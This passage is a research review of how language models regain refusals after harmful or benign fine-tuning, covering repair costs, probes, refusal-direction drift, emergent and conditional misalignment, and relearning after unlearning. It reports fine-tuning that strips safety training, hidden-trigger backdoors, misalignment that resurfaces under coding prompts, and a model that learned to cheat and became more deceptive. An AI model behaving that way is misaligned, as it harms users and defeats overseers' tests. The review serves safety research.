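Zhang and colleagues used the same models, repair example and recipe for both kinds of fine-tuning, so their results allow a better comparison than results from separate papers. SQL training raised the ASR to 18.5% in Llama, 34.5% in Mistral and 27.0% in Qwen, and the repair lowered it to 0.0%, 17.0% and 9.7%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was between 95% and 99%, and the same repair lowered it to 0.0%, 16.4% and 10.0%.

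If we set the threshold at each original model's ASR, one selected example is enough to reach it in every case. The test can't measure anything smaller than one example, so it can't rank harmful and benign fine-tuning by how hard they are to reverse. Reversing harmful fine-tuning may have taken nearly all of that example's effect and reversing benign fine-tuning only a small part of it, but both would count as one example.

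The small differences that remain after repair also don't show which kind of fine-tuning did more damage. After repair, Mistral still answered 61 of the 330 test requests when it had been trained to summarize dialogues, and 54 when it had been trained on harmful data. This difference could easily be chance, since an ASR near 17% measured on 330 requests has a standard error of about two points.

The two most similar starting points also come from Mistral. The model answered 45.2% of harmful requests after dialogue training, and 45.5% of harmful requests without the trigger after hidden-trigger training. The repair lowered these rates to 18.5% and 15.5%. The comparison still isn't clean, because the trigger training was meant to keep the model safe whenever the trigger was absent.

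The number of examples needed for repair could not distinguish damage caused by benign fine-tuning from damage caused by harmful fine-tuning. The number of updates might have, but all the repairs in the table used ten updates, and the team published convergence curves only for harmful fine-tuning.

Comparing this one example with the 10 and 50 that Guo and colleagues used after benign fine-tuning doesn't break the tie. The counts are only upper limits on the number of examples needed, and the two teams' recipes, models and ways of choosing examples differed too much for the counts to show that benign fine-tuning did more damage than harmful fine-tuning, let alone ten to fifty times as much.

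### Refusals the original models didn't give

In every row of the table, the repaired model answers fewer harmful requests than the original did. Llama originally answered 5 of the 330 requests and answered none after the repair. Mistral originally answered 78 and answered 54 after the repair from harmful fine-tuning, so at least 24 requests it used to answer no longer received a harmful reply. If the repair had only lifted the suppression of the old refusals, the ASR should have returned to about its original level. It fell below that level, which suggests that the example also taught the models to refuse more.

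The wording of a repaired model's reply supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues print answers to a dangerous request from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model refuses and explains that the activity is illegal and dangerous. The harmfully fine-tuned model complies. The repaired model refuses in a different style from the original, closing with "Please follow safety guidelines," which closely resembles the end of the repair example. It also names the subject of the request, so it isn't just reciting the example. This is a single reply, but the model seems to combine a newly learned formula with an older ability to adapt a refusal to the request.

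A model can learn to give a new fixed reply to a wide range of requests without any help from earlier safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3-8B model to give one fixed reply to harmful requests while also training it on ordinary instructions. In one version the reply was a refusal, and in another it was a fluent sentence unrelated to safety. Within about 100 updates, the model reproduced either sentence almost perfectly, including on harmful requests it hadn't seen in training.

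The unrelated sentence is the informative case, since safety training couldn't have prepared the model to say it. The model only had to recognize harmful requests as a group, which base models can already do, and learn to give them all the same reply. A repair that generalizes from one refusal to hundreds of requests could therefore work by teaching the model a new reply to requests it already groups together. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen as fast as in the one-example repair, because it used more updates and measured how closely replies matched a fixed sentence, which is a stricter test than ASR.

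The same study compared the gradients that different kinds of reply produced on a batch of four harmful requests. A fixed refusal and an arbitrary fixed sentence produced gradients of similar size (58.6 and 54.4), while natural safe responses written for each request produced much smaller ones (7.3). The large gradients from a short stock refusal could help explain why ten updates on such a refusal are so effective.

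Zhang and colleagues didn't directly test whether the added refusals extended to harmless requests, but they did measure general performance. After SQL training and repair, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 7.16 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, compared with 7.15 before the repair. Its MMLU score was also stable. These results rule out a model that refuses everything, but they don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, where needless refusals usually appear first.

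### What harmful fine-tuning changes inside a model

Measurements of the models' internal states can show differences in damage that a one-example repair can't. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful examples, then applied probes from the original models, unchanged, to the last token before the answer.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and run. They did better than a classifier based only on which words a request contained in 67 of 72 measurements. But the old cut-off between harmful and harmless requests mostly stopped working. On equal numbers of each, it classified at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements, where guessing would score 50%.

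After benign fine-tuning, the probes that Cao and colleagues used also still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at this token, but their original cut-off no longer worked because only the harmful requests' scores had moved. Lee and colleagues instead describe all the scores shifting. The two kinds of fine-tuning may have different effects, but the difference could also come from the choice of requests, since only Lee and colleagues drew harmful and harmless ones from the same collection.

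Because base models separate such requests almost as well, the probes don't show that anything from safety training survived. The experiment on the later layers provides more direct evidence on that question.

### Healthy states and damaged later layers

In this experiment, Lee and colleagues ran the original and the harmfully fine-tuned model on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire state with the original's, for every token of the request and at each step of the answer. The fine-tuned model then finished the computation with its own remaining layers.

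In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusals for at most 5% of harmful requests. The figure was 77–91% at layer 15 and 90–93% at layer 18, close to the original model's 92–96%. States taken from the original model while it processed a harmless request had almost no effect, so the refusals depended on what the imported state contained.

The 16 layers after layer 15 had also gone through harmful fine-tuning, yet they could still turn a healthy state into a refusal. This is better evidence that safety training survived than the patching Guo and colleagues did after benign fine-tuning, where most of the effect came at the last layer. It supports the view that safety training was suppressed rather than erased in the second half of the network, but it provides little evidence about the first half, because the experiment replaced that half's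 output. Lee and colleagues also didn't insert the same states into a base model. Base models can continue a refusal once it has begun, so their later layers might make some use of a healthy state too.

Refusals returned at a greater depth in the network when the model had been fine-tuned on more harmful data. In Llama, the depth increased from 38% of the way through the network after 5 harmful examples to 53% after 100, and the other five models showed the same trend from their smallest successful dose. The average depth didn't change between 50 and 100 examples. This measure therefore detects differences in damage at low doses that the one-example repair doesn't.

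### Restoring refusals by subtraction

Palit and colleagues restored forgotten facts by removing the strongest direction from a fine-tuning update. Lee and colleagues tried nearly the same method to restore refusals, removing the two strongest directions from the harmful update to each weight matrix without training on any safety examples.

Across 12 runs with three models, the original models refused an average of 95.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. They refused 1.0% after harmful fine-tuning and 94.0% after the subtraction. On two other collections, the repaired models refused about 82%, compared with 88% and 94% originally. Removing two random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control because those directions also accounted for less of the update.

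Lee and colleagues tested for needless refusals with XSTest, which includes harmless requests worded to sound dangerous. The original models refused 3.5% of these, and the repaired models refused 0.8%. The subtraction therefore restored slightly fewer refusals than the original models had, both needed and needless, whereas the one-example training produced more. The subtraction gives the model no refusals to imitate, so the refusals that return must come from what it already had. This is stronger evidence than a low re-alignment cost that brief harmful fine-tuning suppresses safety training rather than erases it.

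Part of the effect could come from undoing the fine-tuning, as with Palit and colleagues' edit. To see how much other learning survived, Lee and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples. When they removed just enough directions to restore refusals, the models kept 98% of their gain in the probability of correct answers to the ordinary examples, but only 28% of their gain in how closely their written answers matched the reference.

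The method also worked less well when the harmful fine-tuning ran longer or changed more of the model's weights. After three epochs of harmful training on the attention weights alone, it restored 99% of Llama's original refusal rate. When the harmful training also changed the MLP weights, it restored 74%, and when the training ran for eight epochs instead of three, it restored 35%. Longer training may have erased some of the structure, or it may have spread the suppression over more than two directions. The one-example repair, by contrast, gave nearly the same result after 100 and 1,000 harmful examples.

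### Changes in the refusal directions

Pure suppression would leave the structure behind refusals where safety training had put it. Two sets of measurements suggest that harmful fine-tuning moves it.

*RefusalGuard* describes refusal as depending on a small group of directions in a model's activations, which together form a cone. Its researchers found the cone in the original Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned the model and then looked for the cone again. They measured the change as

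drift = 1 − (average cosine of the angles between the old and new directions),

which is 0 if the two cones span the same space and 1 if they are at right angles. With only 10 harmful examples, the drift rose steadily as training went on, and harmful requests activated the original directions less and less. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning displaces the structure and doesn't merely stop the model from using it.

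Their detailed figures come from a run of ordinary fine-tuning whose data they don't specify. The drift reached 0.31, meaning the average cosine fell to 0.69, and the ASR rose from 7% to 41%. Activity on harmful requests also became more concentrated, with the strongest of the four directions carrying 53% of it, up from 31% in the original model. When the researchers penalized changes along the refusal directions during training, the drift reached only 0.11 and the ASR 12%.

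Tian and colleagues found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests also rotated after harmful fine-tuning, by an average of 54.4°. Across five models, the probability that a response starts with a refusal fell from 52–92% to 3–7%.

A rotated structure may still work, since the layers that produce a direction and the layers that use it can change together. An old probe would then no longer fit, but the model could behave as before. Neither set of measurements includes a baseline for rotation when fine-tuning leaves refusals intact and no special method protects them. The rotation is therefore evidence against the simplest version of suppression, in which the old structure doesn't change at all, but it doesn't establish that the structure was removed. Together with the patching and subtraction results, it fits a mixed account in which brief harmful fine-tuning overrides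 much of the structure and distorts part of it.

### A fair comparison

To compare the two kinds of damage properly, a researcher would fine-tune copies of one chat model on benign and on harmful data, save checkpoints often, and pair checkpoints with the same attack success rate (ASR). In the *RefusalGuard* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69–75% of harmful requests after training on 10 harmful examples, but only 33–40% after training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions. If those models were repaired as they stood, a difference in how much retraining they needed could come from the type of data or from the starting ASR. A checkpoint from early in the harmful run, when the ASR was about 35%, would be a better match for the benign models.

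The paired models should also have lost the same amount of general ability, measured with MMLU and with open-ended harmless requests. Otherwise one might need more repair because it became worse at learning or at writing coherent answers. Recording how far the weights moved would also help, since harmful data train compliance directly and may reach a given ASR with a much smaller change.

The researcher then has to repair both models with the same recipe and the same randomly drawn repair sets. Searching for the best example separately for each model would make the comparison partly a measure of how well the search worked. Each condition also requires several fine-tuning runs, because Cao and colleagues found that three runs with the same model and data differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

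A full curve of ASR against the size of the repair set is more useful than one successful size, because the ranking can depend on the threshold. Suppose both models start at 40%, and the repair has these effects:

| Safety examples | ASR after benign fine-tuning | ASR after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | 4% | 3% |
| 8 | 3% | 1% |

Which model needs more examples to repair depends on the threshold, so reporting only one threshold would give an incomplete comparison. At 10%, the benignly fine-tuned model needs one example and the harmfully fine-tuned model needs two. At 3%, they need eight and four, respectively.

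If training on one example repairs both models, the researcher has to weaken the repair until differences appear. Testing after every update would show whether, for example, one model recovers after two updates and the other after eight. Lowering the learning rate for both would widen the gap between their recovery times, measured in updates.

Each kind of fine-tuning needs its own never-aligned reference model. One would go through the benign training and the other through the harmful training before both learned to refuse. Harmful examples directly teach the opposite of refusing, so they could make refusals harder to learn even in a model with no safety training to lose. The harmfully fine-tuned chat model may need more examples to relearn refusals than the benignly fine-tuned one. If the two references need equal numbers of examples, the extra examples probably reflect greater loss of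 the earlier safety training. If the references differ by just as much as the chat models, the extra examples are due to the harmful data's effect on learning to refuse.

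## When re-alignment restores test scores but not behaviour everywhere

Re-alignment cost is the amount of training a model needs to pass a chosen test, so it misses harmful behavior that the test doesn't look for. The best-documented cases involve emergent misalignment, which differs from the loss of refusals. Researchers at OpenAI brought one model's misalignment score close to zero with at most 200 ordinary examples. Another team trained a similar model on 10,000 such examples, but it still occasionally gave malicious answers when the prompt resembled its earlier harmful training.

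### How emergent misalignment differs from lost refusals

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when asked. An emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful to a user who only mentions being bored, so the usual tests for emergent misalignment consist mostly of harmless questions. Tests of refusal can miss it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also tried StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, on their emergently misaligned models. They saw no strong sign of misalignment on this test and concluded that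 answers to harmful questions had largely stayed the same.

Emergent misalignment also doesn't depend on losing safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse and had rewarded for answering every request. Before they fine-tuned it on bad data, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the same fine-tuning made the safety-trained version. If emergent misalignment were only what remains when safety training is gone, this model should have shown it from the start. Removing emergent misalignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean restoring the old safety training.

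### Repair with secure code or health advice

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. To repair the model, they trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. Both datasets contain ordinary helpful answers, whereas earlier repairs used refusals. They tested the models on 44 prompts, and a judge counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

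After 35 updates, the copy trained on secure code gave 0.1% misaligned answers (a single ambiguous answer), and the copy trained on health advice gave 0.5%. At four examples per update, 35 updates use 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. With a threshold of 1% misaligned answers, the re-alignment cost on this test is therefore at most about 200 examples, even with data from an unrelated field.

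Re-alignment takes longer when measured by a wider test. Wang and colleagues also ran 179 prompts covering more kinds of misbehavior. Every kind became less common during the repair, but some took much longer to return to their baseline than the 35 updates needed on the narrower test, and some still hadn't returned after 180.

The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code, the habit that had caused the original problem, than the copy repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original field reverses the harmful fine-tuning more effectively, while data from another field mainly stops the misbehavior from spreading. That may be right, but training on secure code also gives a model direct practice at the skill being tested, so it could improve the result on this test without reversing anything else.

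They also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced them. During the repair with health advice, the feature's activity fell along with the misaligned answers but didn't return to its original level.

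An active feature isn't itself bad behavior, and the team didn't trace any remaining misbehavior to this leftover activity. But the activity may still matter, because the feature can respond to changes that the 44 prompts miss. In models trained on data of which only 5% was incorrect, the feature was already more active while the misalignment score was still 0%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

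### Misalignment that returns with a coding prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, changed the prompt to look for misalignment that remained after re-alignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations. The users' messages came from a public collection of requests for help, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. Re-alignment on 10,000 conversations took 2,500 updates, about 70 times as many as Wang and colleagues needed to pass their main test.

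Each repaired model answered eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each with no special instructions. It also answered them 100 times each with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to put its answer in a Python string. This prompt only makes the conversation look more like the insecure-code training and doesn't ask for anything harmful.

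More benign training reduced misaligned answers in both conditions. After 10,000 benign examples, about 0.1% or less of answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 0.41% under the coding prompt, which Dubiński and colleagues put at ten times the ordinary rate. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. They call this pattern conditional misalignment.

The difference is real but small. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with about one on ordinary prompts. In the checkpoint the researchers examined most closely, the misaligned answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model they trained on up to about 43,000 benign examples. It also appeared when they took the benign data from Alpaca and when they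 used other cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

Mixing the bad data with benign data from the beginning can hide much more misalignment in the same way. The table compares GPT-4o models from the two experiments.

| Training | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
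| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

All three models appear almost free of misalignment on ordinary prompts. Under the coding prompt, the mixtures are more than 50 times as misaligned as the model that received its benign training afterwards. Later benign training evidently removed most of the conditional misalignment, but testing on ordinary prompts alone would not have shown this.

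Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case in which more misalignment remained. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had become misaligned by learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

### Which prompts count as the test

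The definition of re-alignment cost can include context. Let A(model, n, c) be the average rate of bad answers in context c after repair with n examples. For a set of contexts C, the cost is

N(model, t, C) = the smallest n for which A(model, n, c) ≤ t in every context c in C.

Adding a context to C can raise the re-alignment cost but never lower it. For the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, with a threshold of 0.2%, the cost is at most 10,000 examples on ordinary prompts, but more than 10,000 if C also includes the coding prompt. With a threshold of 0.5%, 10,000 examples are enough in both contexts, so the difference would not show.

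Averaging over contexts can hide it too. Suppose 5% of the test prompts use the coding prompt, with a rate of 0.41%, and the rest are ordinary, with a rate of 0.04%. The overall rate is then 0.06%, which meets a threshold of 0.1%. Including a few unusual prompts in a large test set is therefore not enough, and the researcher has to report the rate in each context separately.

It is harder to know which contexts to include. Dubiński and colleagues knew where to look because they knew the bad data were code, but a company repairing someone else's model may not know what data it was trained on. The cues are also hard to guess. In another experiment by the same team, a model trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing could still take on a Hitler persona when told *never* to adopt one.

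Repairing a model with refusals does not always leave such gaps. The one-example repair of Llama also worked on requests that contained a hidden trigger. One possible reason is that training on refusals directly counteracts compliance with harmful requests, whereas training on ordinary helpful conversations does little to counteract malice in a coding context. No one has yet tested this by trying both kinds of repair on the same conditionally misaligned model. Repairing the model with secure code would also be useful, since Dubiński and colleagues used only general benign data.

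Safety after repair can also vary with the subject of a harmful request. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired harmfully fine-tuned models with either 950 safety examples from 19 categories of harm or 500 examples from 10 categories. The larger and broader set worked better. Before repair, the models differed considerably in which categories they were unsafe in. Afterwards, models repaired with the same set had similar patterns of weakness across categories, and these patterns differed between the two sets. The remaining weaknesses therefore depended mainly on the repair data, and an overall attack success rate (ASR) wouldn't reveal them.

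### Response length and the 40-example recovery

The harmless examples in a repair set can differ from the harmful ones in more than their content. Rao and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They also ran a sequence that started and ended with good advice. Some runs used a minimal LoRA of rank 1, and others used rank 32 with adapters throughout the model. At regular intervals, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each.

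Recovery looked easy at first, because misaligned answers dropped sharply after five updates on a total of 40 examples of good advice. (The paper lists a batch size of 2, so the software probably combined four batches in each update.) The repair also seemed to protect the model, which stayed aligned even when Rao and colleagues trained it on bad advice a second time.

But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the data to make each good answer about as long as its bad counterpart, the protection disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

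According to the paper's abstract, rapid re-alignment "largely" disappears once the lengths match. But according to the plot caption and the discussion, models in the length-matched runs still re-aligned, going through repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment. The plot therefore supports the narrower conclusion that length-matched data still repaired the model, but the repair no longer protected it from further bad data. The paper doesn't give the number of examples needed for the length-matched recovery, so we can't assume it was also 40.

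Answer length could distort a re-alignment cost in at least two ways. First, long answers contain more tokens to learn from. If good answers are three times as long as bad ones, 40 good answers provide as much text as 120 bad ones, and a count of examples understates how much training the repair took. Second, the model may learn to write in the longer style, and a judge may rate long, careful-sounding answers as better aligned. Rao and colleagues didn't determine which of these effects occurred, if either.

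In repairs of refusals, the difference in length usually goes the other way, because a refusal may be one sentence long while a compliant answer to a harmful request can fill a page. A model's ASR might therefore fall partly because the model has learned to reply briefly, without learning much about harm. The "I don't understand" reply that repaired Llama in one test is both short and unhelpful. As a control, a researcher could train another copy of the weakened model on harmless requests with helpful answers as short as the refusals. If its ASR also fell, brevity would account for part of the repair.

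### Repeated damage and repair

If a repair restores only what the test measures, the model may be easier to damage again. In the *DANGERLENS* experiment, earlier exposure to harmful examples made refusals less durable, which gives some reason to expect this, but the experiment didn't test a repaired model.

In each of five rounds, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 390 harmful examples to damage its safety training, then on the 950 safety examples to repair it. Both steps used ORPO, which trains a model to imitate preferred answers and favor them over rejected ones. The model then answered 1,900 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was unsafe.

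Over successive rounds of harmful training and repair, the repairs left more and more unsafe answers. But the harmful training also became less effective, so the model was less unsafe after later attacks than after the first. General ability declined modestly. The model seems to have become harder to make either safer or less safe, perhaps because traces of the earlier rounds remained in its weights.

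These measurements show the model's behaviour after a fixed amount of training, not how quickly it changed. Since each repair left more unsafe answers than the one before, meeting a strict threshold would probably have required more safety examples in later rounds. Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test this because they didn't vary the size of the repair set. We also can't tell whether a later attack did most of its damage in fewer updates than the first.

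Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that alignment is easy to undo because a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. In their experiments, performance on the alignment data fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behavior. They also report that more deeply aligned models return to that behavior faster.

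Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, because a model that predicts text well can also store it compactly. Let P be the pretraining data, A the much smaller alignment data, and l the size of a new data set relative to A. If γ measures how poorly the model compresses a data set, then for small l

dγ_A/dl = Θ(k × dγ_P/dl), where k = |P| / |A|.

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, new data worsen the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same pull. Building on this idea, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that training examples with large gradients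 may cause most of the return to pretrained behavior.

We can't use the theorem to determine whether a repaired model is more fragile than the original. It describes a model that has learned all the data sets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. Damage and repair only add data, and the repair examples would count as more alignment data.

The finding that deeply aligned models return faster is more directly relevant to the question, since a repaired model has been through safety training twice. But Guo and colleagues' results with extra safety training show no simple pattern. After brief benign fine-tuning, one Llama copy with the extra training did worse than the released model and another did better.

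A return to pretrained behavior explains at most part of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned Qwen models with their pretrained model, question by question. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the typical harmlessness score of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The average correlation between the misaligned and pretrained scores was 0.30, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions. If the models had simply returned to their pretrained behavior, the scores should have matched much more closely.

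To test whether repair leaves a model fragile, a researcher could count how many harmful examples it takes to raise the repaired model's ASR above a threshold such as 50%, and compare that count with the original model's. Both models should start at the same ASR. A third model should receive the repair examples without the earlier damage, because extra safety training might change the count by itself. If the original model needed 20 harmful examples, the third model 18 and the repaired model 8, most of the added fragility would come from the earlier damage, even though all three had passed the same refusal test.

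## Why a low cost does not by itself prove that safety survived

Unless a model without safety training would need clearly more examples, a low re-alignment cost is not evidence that the training survived. The re-alignment studies didn't measure how many examples such a model would need, but the number may be small. In one experiment, base models refused nearly all direct harmful requests after training on 256 safety examples, the smallest set tried. In another, they did so with only two safety examples in the prompt.

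### How much a low cost can prove

A successful repair supports suppression over removal only to the extent that suppression makes it more likely. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds of suppression after the result = odds before × P(low cost | suppression) / P(low cost | removal).

Suppose ten examples restore refusals in 95% of models whose safety training is only suppressed. If they also restore refusals in 5% of models that have lost the training completely, a successful repair makes the odds of suppression 19 times higher. If they restore refusals in 90% of those models, a successful repair raises the odds by only about 6%.

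A model that has lost random facts, such as the invented biographies that Zheng and colleagues used, has only a tiny chance of recovering them. If ten such facts each have eight equally likely answers, the model will guess all ten correctly about once in a billion attempts. A researcher can calculate this chance without training a reference model.

Refusals are different because nearly all harmful requests call for the same reply. The first repair example already contains that reply, and base models can already group harmful requests together. We can't calculate how often a model with no safety training would extend the reply to the whole group, so someone has to measure it.

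Some details of a chat model's refusals are close to arbitrary. The original model might refuse a question about picking locks but answer one about copying keys, and a model couldn't learn that from a small repair set. A researcher could repair the weakened model and a never-aligned reference with the same examples, then check which one better matches the original's decisions on borderline requests. If the weakened model does, it probably kept something from its safety training. Comparing overall ASR can't show this, because two models can answer the same number of harmful requests without answering the same ones.

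### Teaching refusals to base models

The best available figures on learning safety for the first time come from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which studies why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. To avoid the influence of earlier training, Kim and Kim started from four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. The safety examples came from a collection that Bianchi and colleagues released with their 2023 work on safety-tuned LLaMA models.

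Kim and Kim rewrote the safety replies in several forms and trained a separate copy of each model on each form. The table compares two of these forms. One begins with a stock refusal and then explains it, and the other gives only the explanation. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, and the harmless ones, which only sound dangerous, come from XSTest.

| Base model | Harmful answered: refusal and reason | Harmful answered: reason only | Harmless answered: refusal and reason | Harmless answered: reason only |
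|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 2% | 39% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 4% | 49% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 3% | 37% | 65% |

The models therefore reached an AdvBench score that would look like successful re-alignment, even though they had no earlier safety training to recover. The only other set sizes Kim and Kim tried were larger, at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples, so first-time alignment takes at most 256 examples under their recipe, and ten or twenty might have been enough.

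Other tests were harder. On HarmBench, the Llama models still answered 25–31% of harmful requests, depending on the form of the safety replies, and the Mistral models answered 20–32%. A harder test should give a higher first-time cost, which would make any savings easier to detect.

Kim and Kim also got base models to refuse without any training. They took a prompt that makes a base model act as an assistant by showing it three answered questions, and added two safety examples. With this prompt, Llama answered 4–6% of the AdvBench requests and Mistral answered none. Every prompt they compared included the two safety examples, so we can't tell how the models would have behaved without them. The examples also don't count as a re-alignment cost, because prompting doesn't change the weights. But the result suggests that a base model needs very little information to start refusing.

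However, the newly taught refusals were crude. After training on refusals with reasons, the four models fully answered only 37–49% of the harmless requests. The safety-trained models in *Spectral Unforgetting* refused only 2–8% of harmless XSTest requests before fine-tuning. The two studies score answers differently, with Kim and Kim counting a partial refusal as a failure to answer, but the gap is large.

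A better definition of re-alignment cost would therefore require the model to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones. For example, the target could be an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 5% with at least 90% of harmless requests answered. After ten examples, a weakened model that could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones might meet both conditions, while a never-aligned model might meet only the ASR condition. The two models would have the same re-alignment cost if the target were based on ASR alone.

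### The savings we can calculate so far

For refusals, we have only upper limits on the two costs used to calculate savings. Guo and colleagues repaired a model with ten examples after brief benign fine-tuning, so its cost is between 1 and 10 examples. Kim and Kim's result puts the reference cost between 1 and 256 examples. If the weakened model needs one example and the reference model needs 256, the savings are 99.6%. If the weakened model needs ten and the reference model needs one, the savings are −900%, because relearning would take ten times as much data as learning for the first time.

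Zhang, He and colleagues used a single selected example after harmful fine-tuning, which narrows this range only a little. One example is the smallest possible cost, so the savings can't be negative, but they could still be anywhere from 0% to 99.6%.

Even these ranges depend on comparing studies that aren't comparable. Guo and colleagues measured attack success rate on HEx-PHI after a repair that followed full fine-tuning, while Kim and Kim used AdvBench and LoRA. Kim and Kim's models also had to learn to follow instructions while they learned to refuse, and they hadn't gone through the fine-tuning that weakened Guo and colleagues' models. The comparison still lacks a measured cost for a matched model that was never aligned.

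### Relearning speed in research on unlearning

Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove specified knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest, so they treat quick relearning of that knowledge as a sign that a method has failed. Some of them have compared relearning speed with a reference model's, a comparison that is missing for refusals.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until almost no difference remained. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to copy the oracle in the same way.

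All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. Over 500 updates on Korean text, however, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle did, while the new network learned at about the oracle's speed. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to make a model forget multiplication and division. The bilingual model and the new network had both learned to imitate the oracle, so imitation can't explain the faster relearning. The bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that no longer showed in its outputs.

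This is good evidence that relearning speed can detect suppression, but Korean is an easier case than refusal. A model that knows only English needs a lot of training to learn Korean, so even a moderate reduction in that training is visible. If a never-aligned model can learn to refuse from a few examples, a model that kept its safety training can need only slightly fewer.

Lee, Foote and colleagues also varied how much of the old structure they destroyed. They replaced the weights W of a model with suppressed knowledge by

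(1 − α)W + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights it replaces. They then trained the damaged model to copy the outputs it had given before the damage. More noise required more computation but made relearning slower. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

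A similar series could calibrate re-alignment cost. A researcher would take a chat model with weakened refusals, add different amounts of noise, restore the model's other behavior by copying, and measure the cost each time. If the cost rose steadily with the noise, it could measure how much safety training remains. If it stayed at a few examples until nearly all the safety training was gone, a researcher could infer little from a low cost about how much had been erased.

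### Savings against networks that never saw a class

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) report enough numbers in *Erased, but Not Gone* to calculate savings. They used several unlearning methods to make image classifiers forget one of ten classes, then retrained the networks on five images of that class. They counted the epochs until accuracy on new images of the class reached 90%. As a reference, they trained ten networks from scratch without the class.

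| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

Savings are 20–48% for SSD and 64–69% for POUR-D compared with the successful reference runs. These figures are rough because they exclude the runs that never reached 90%, but both methods seem to have left something that made the class easier to relearn.

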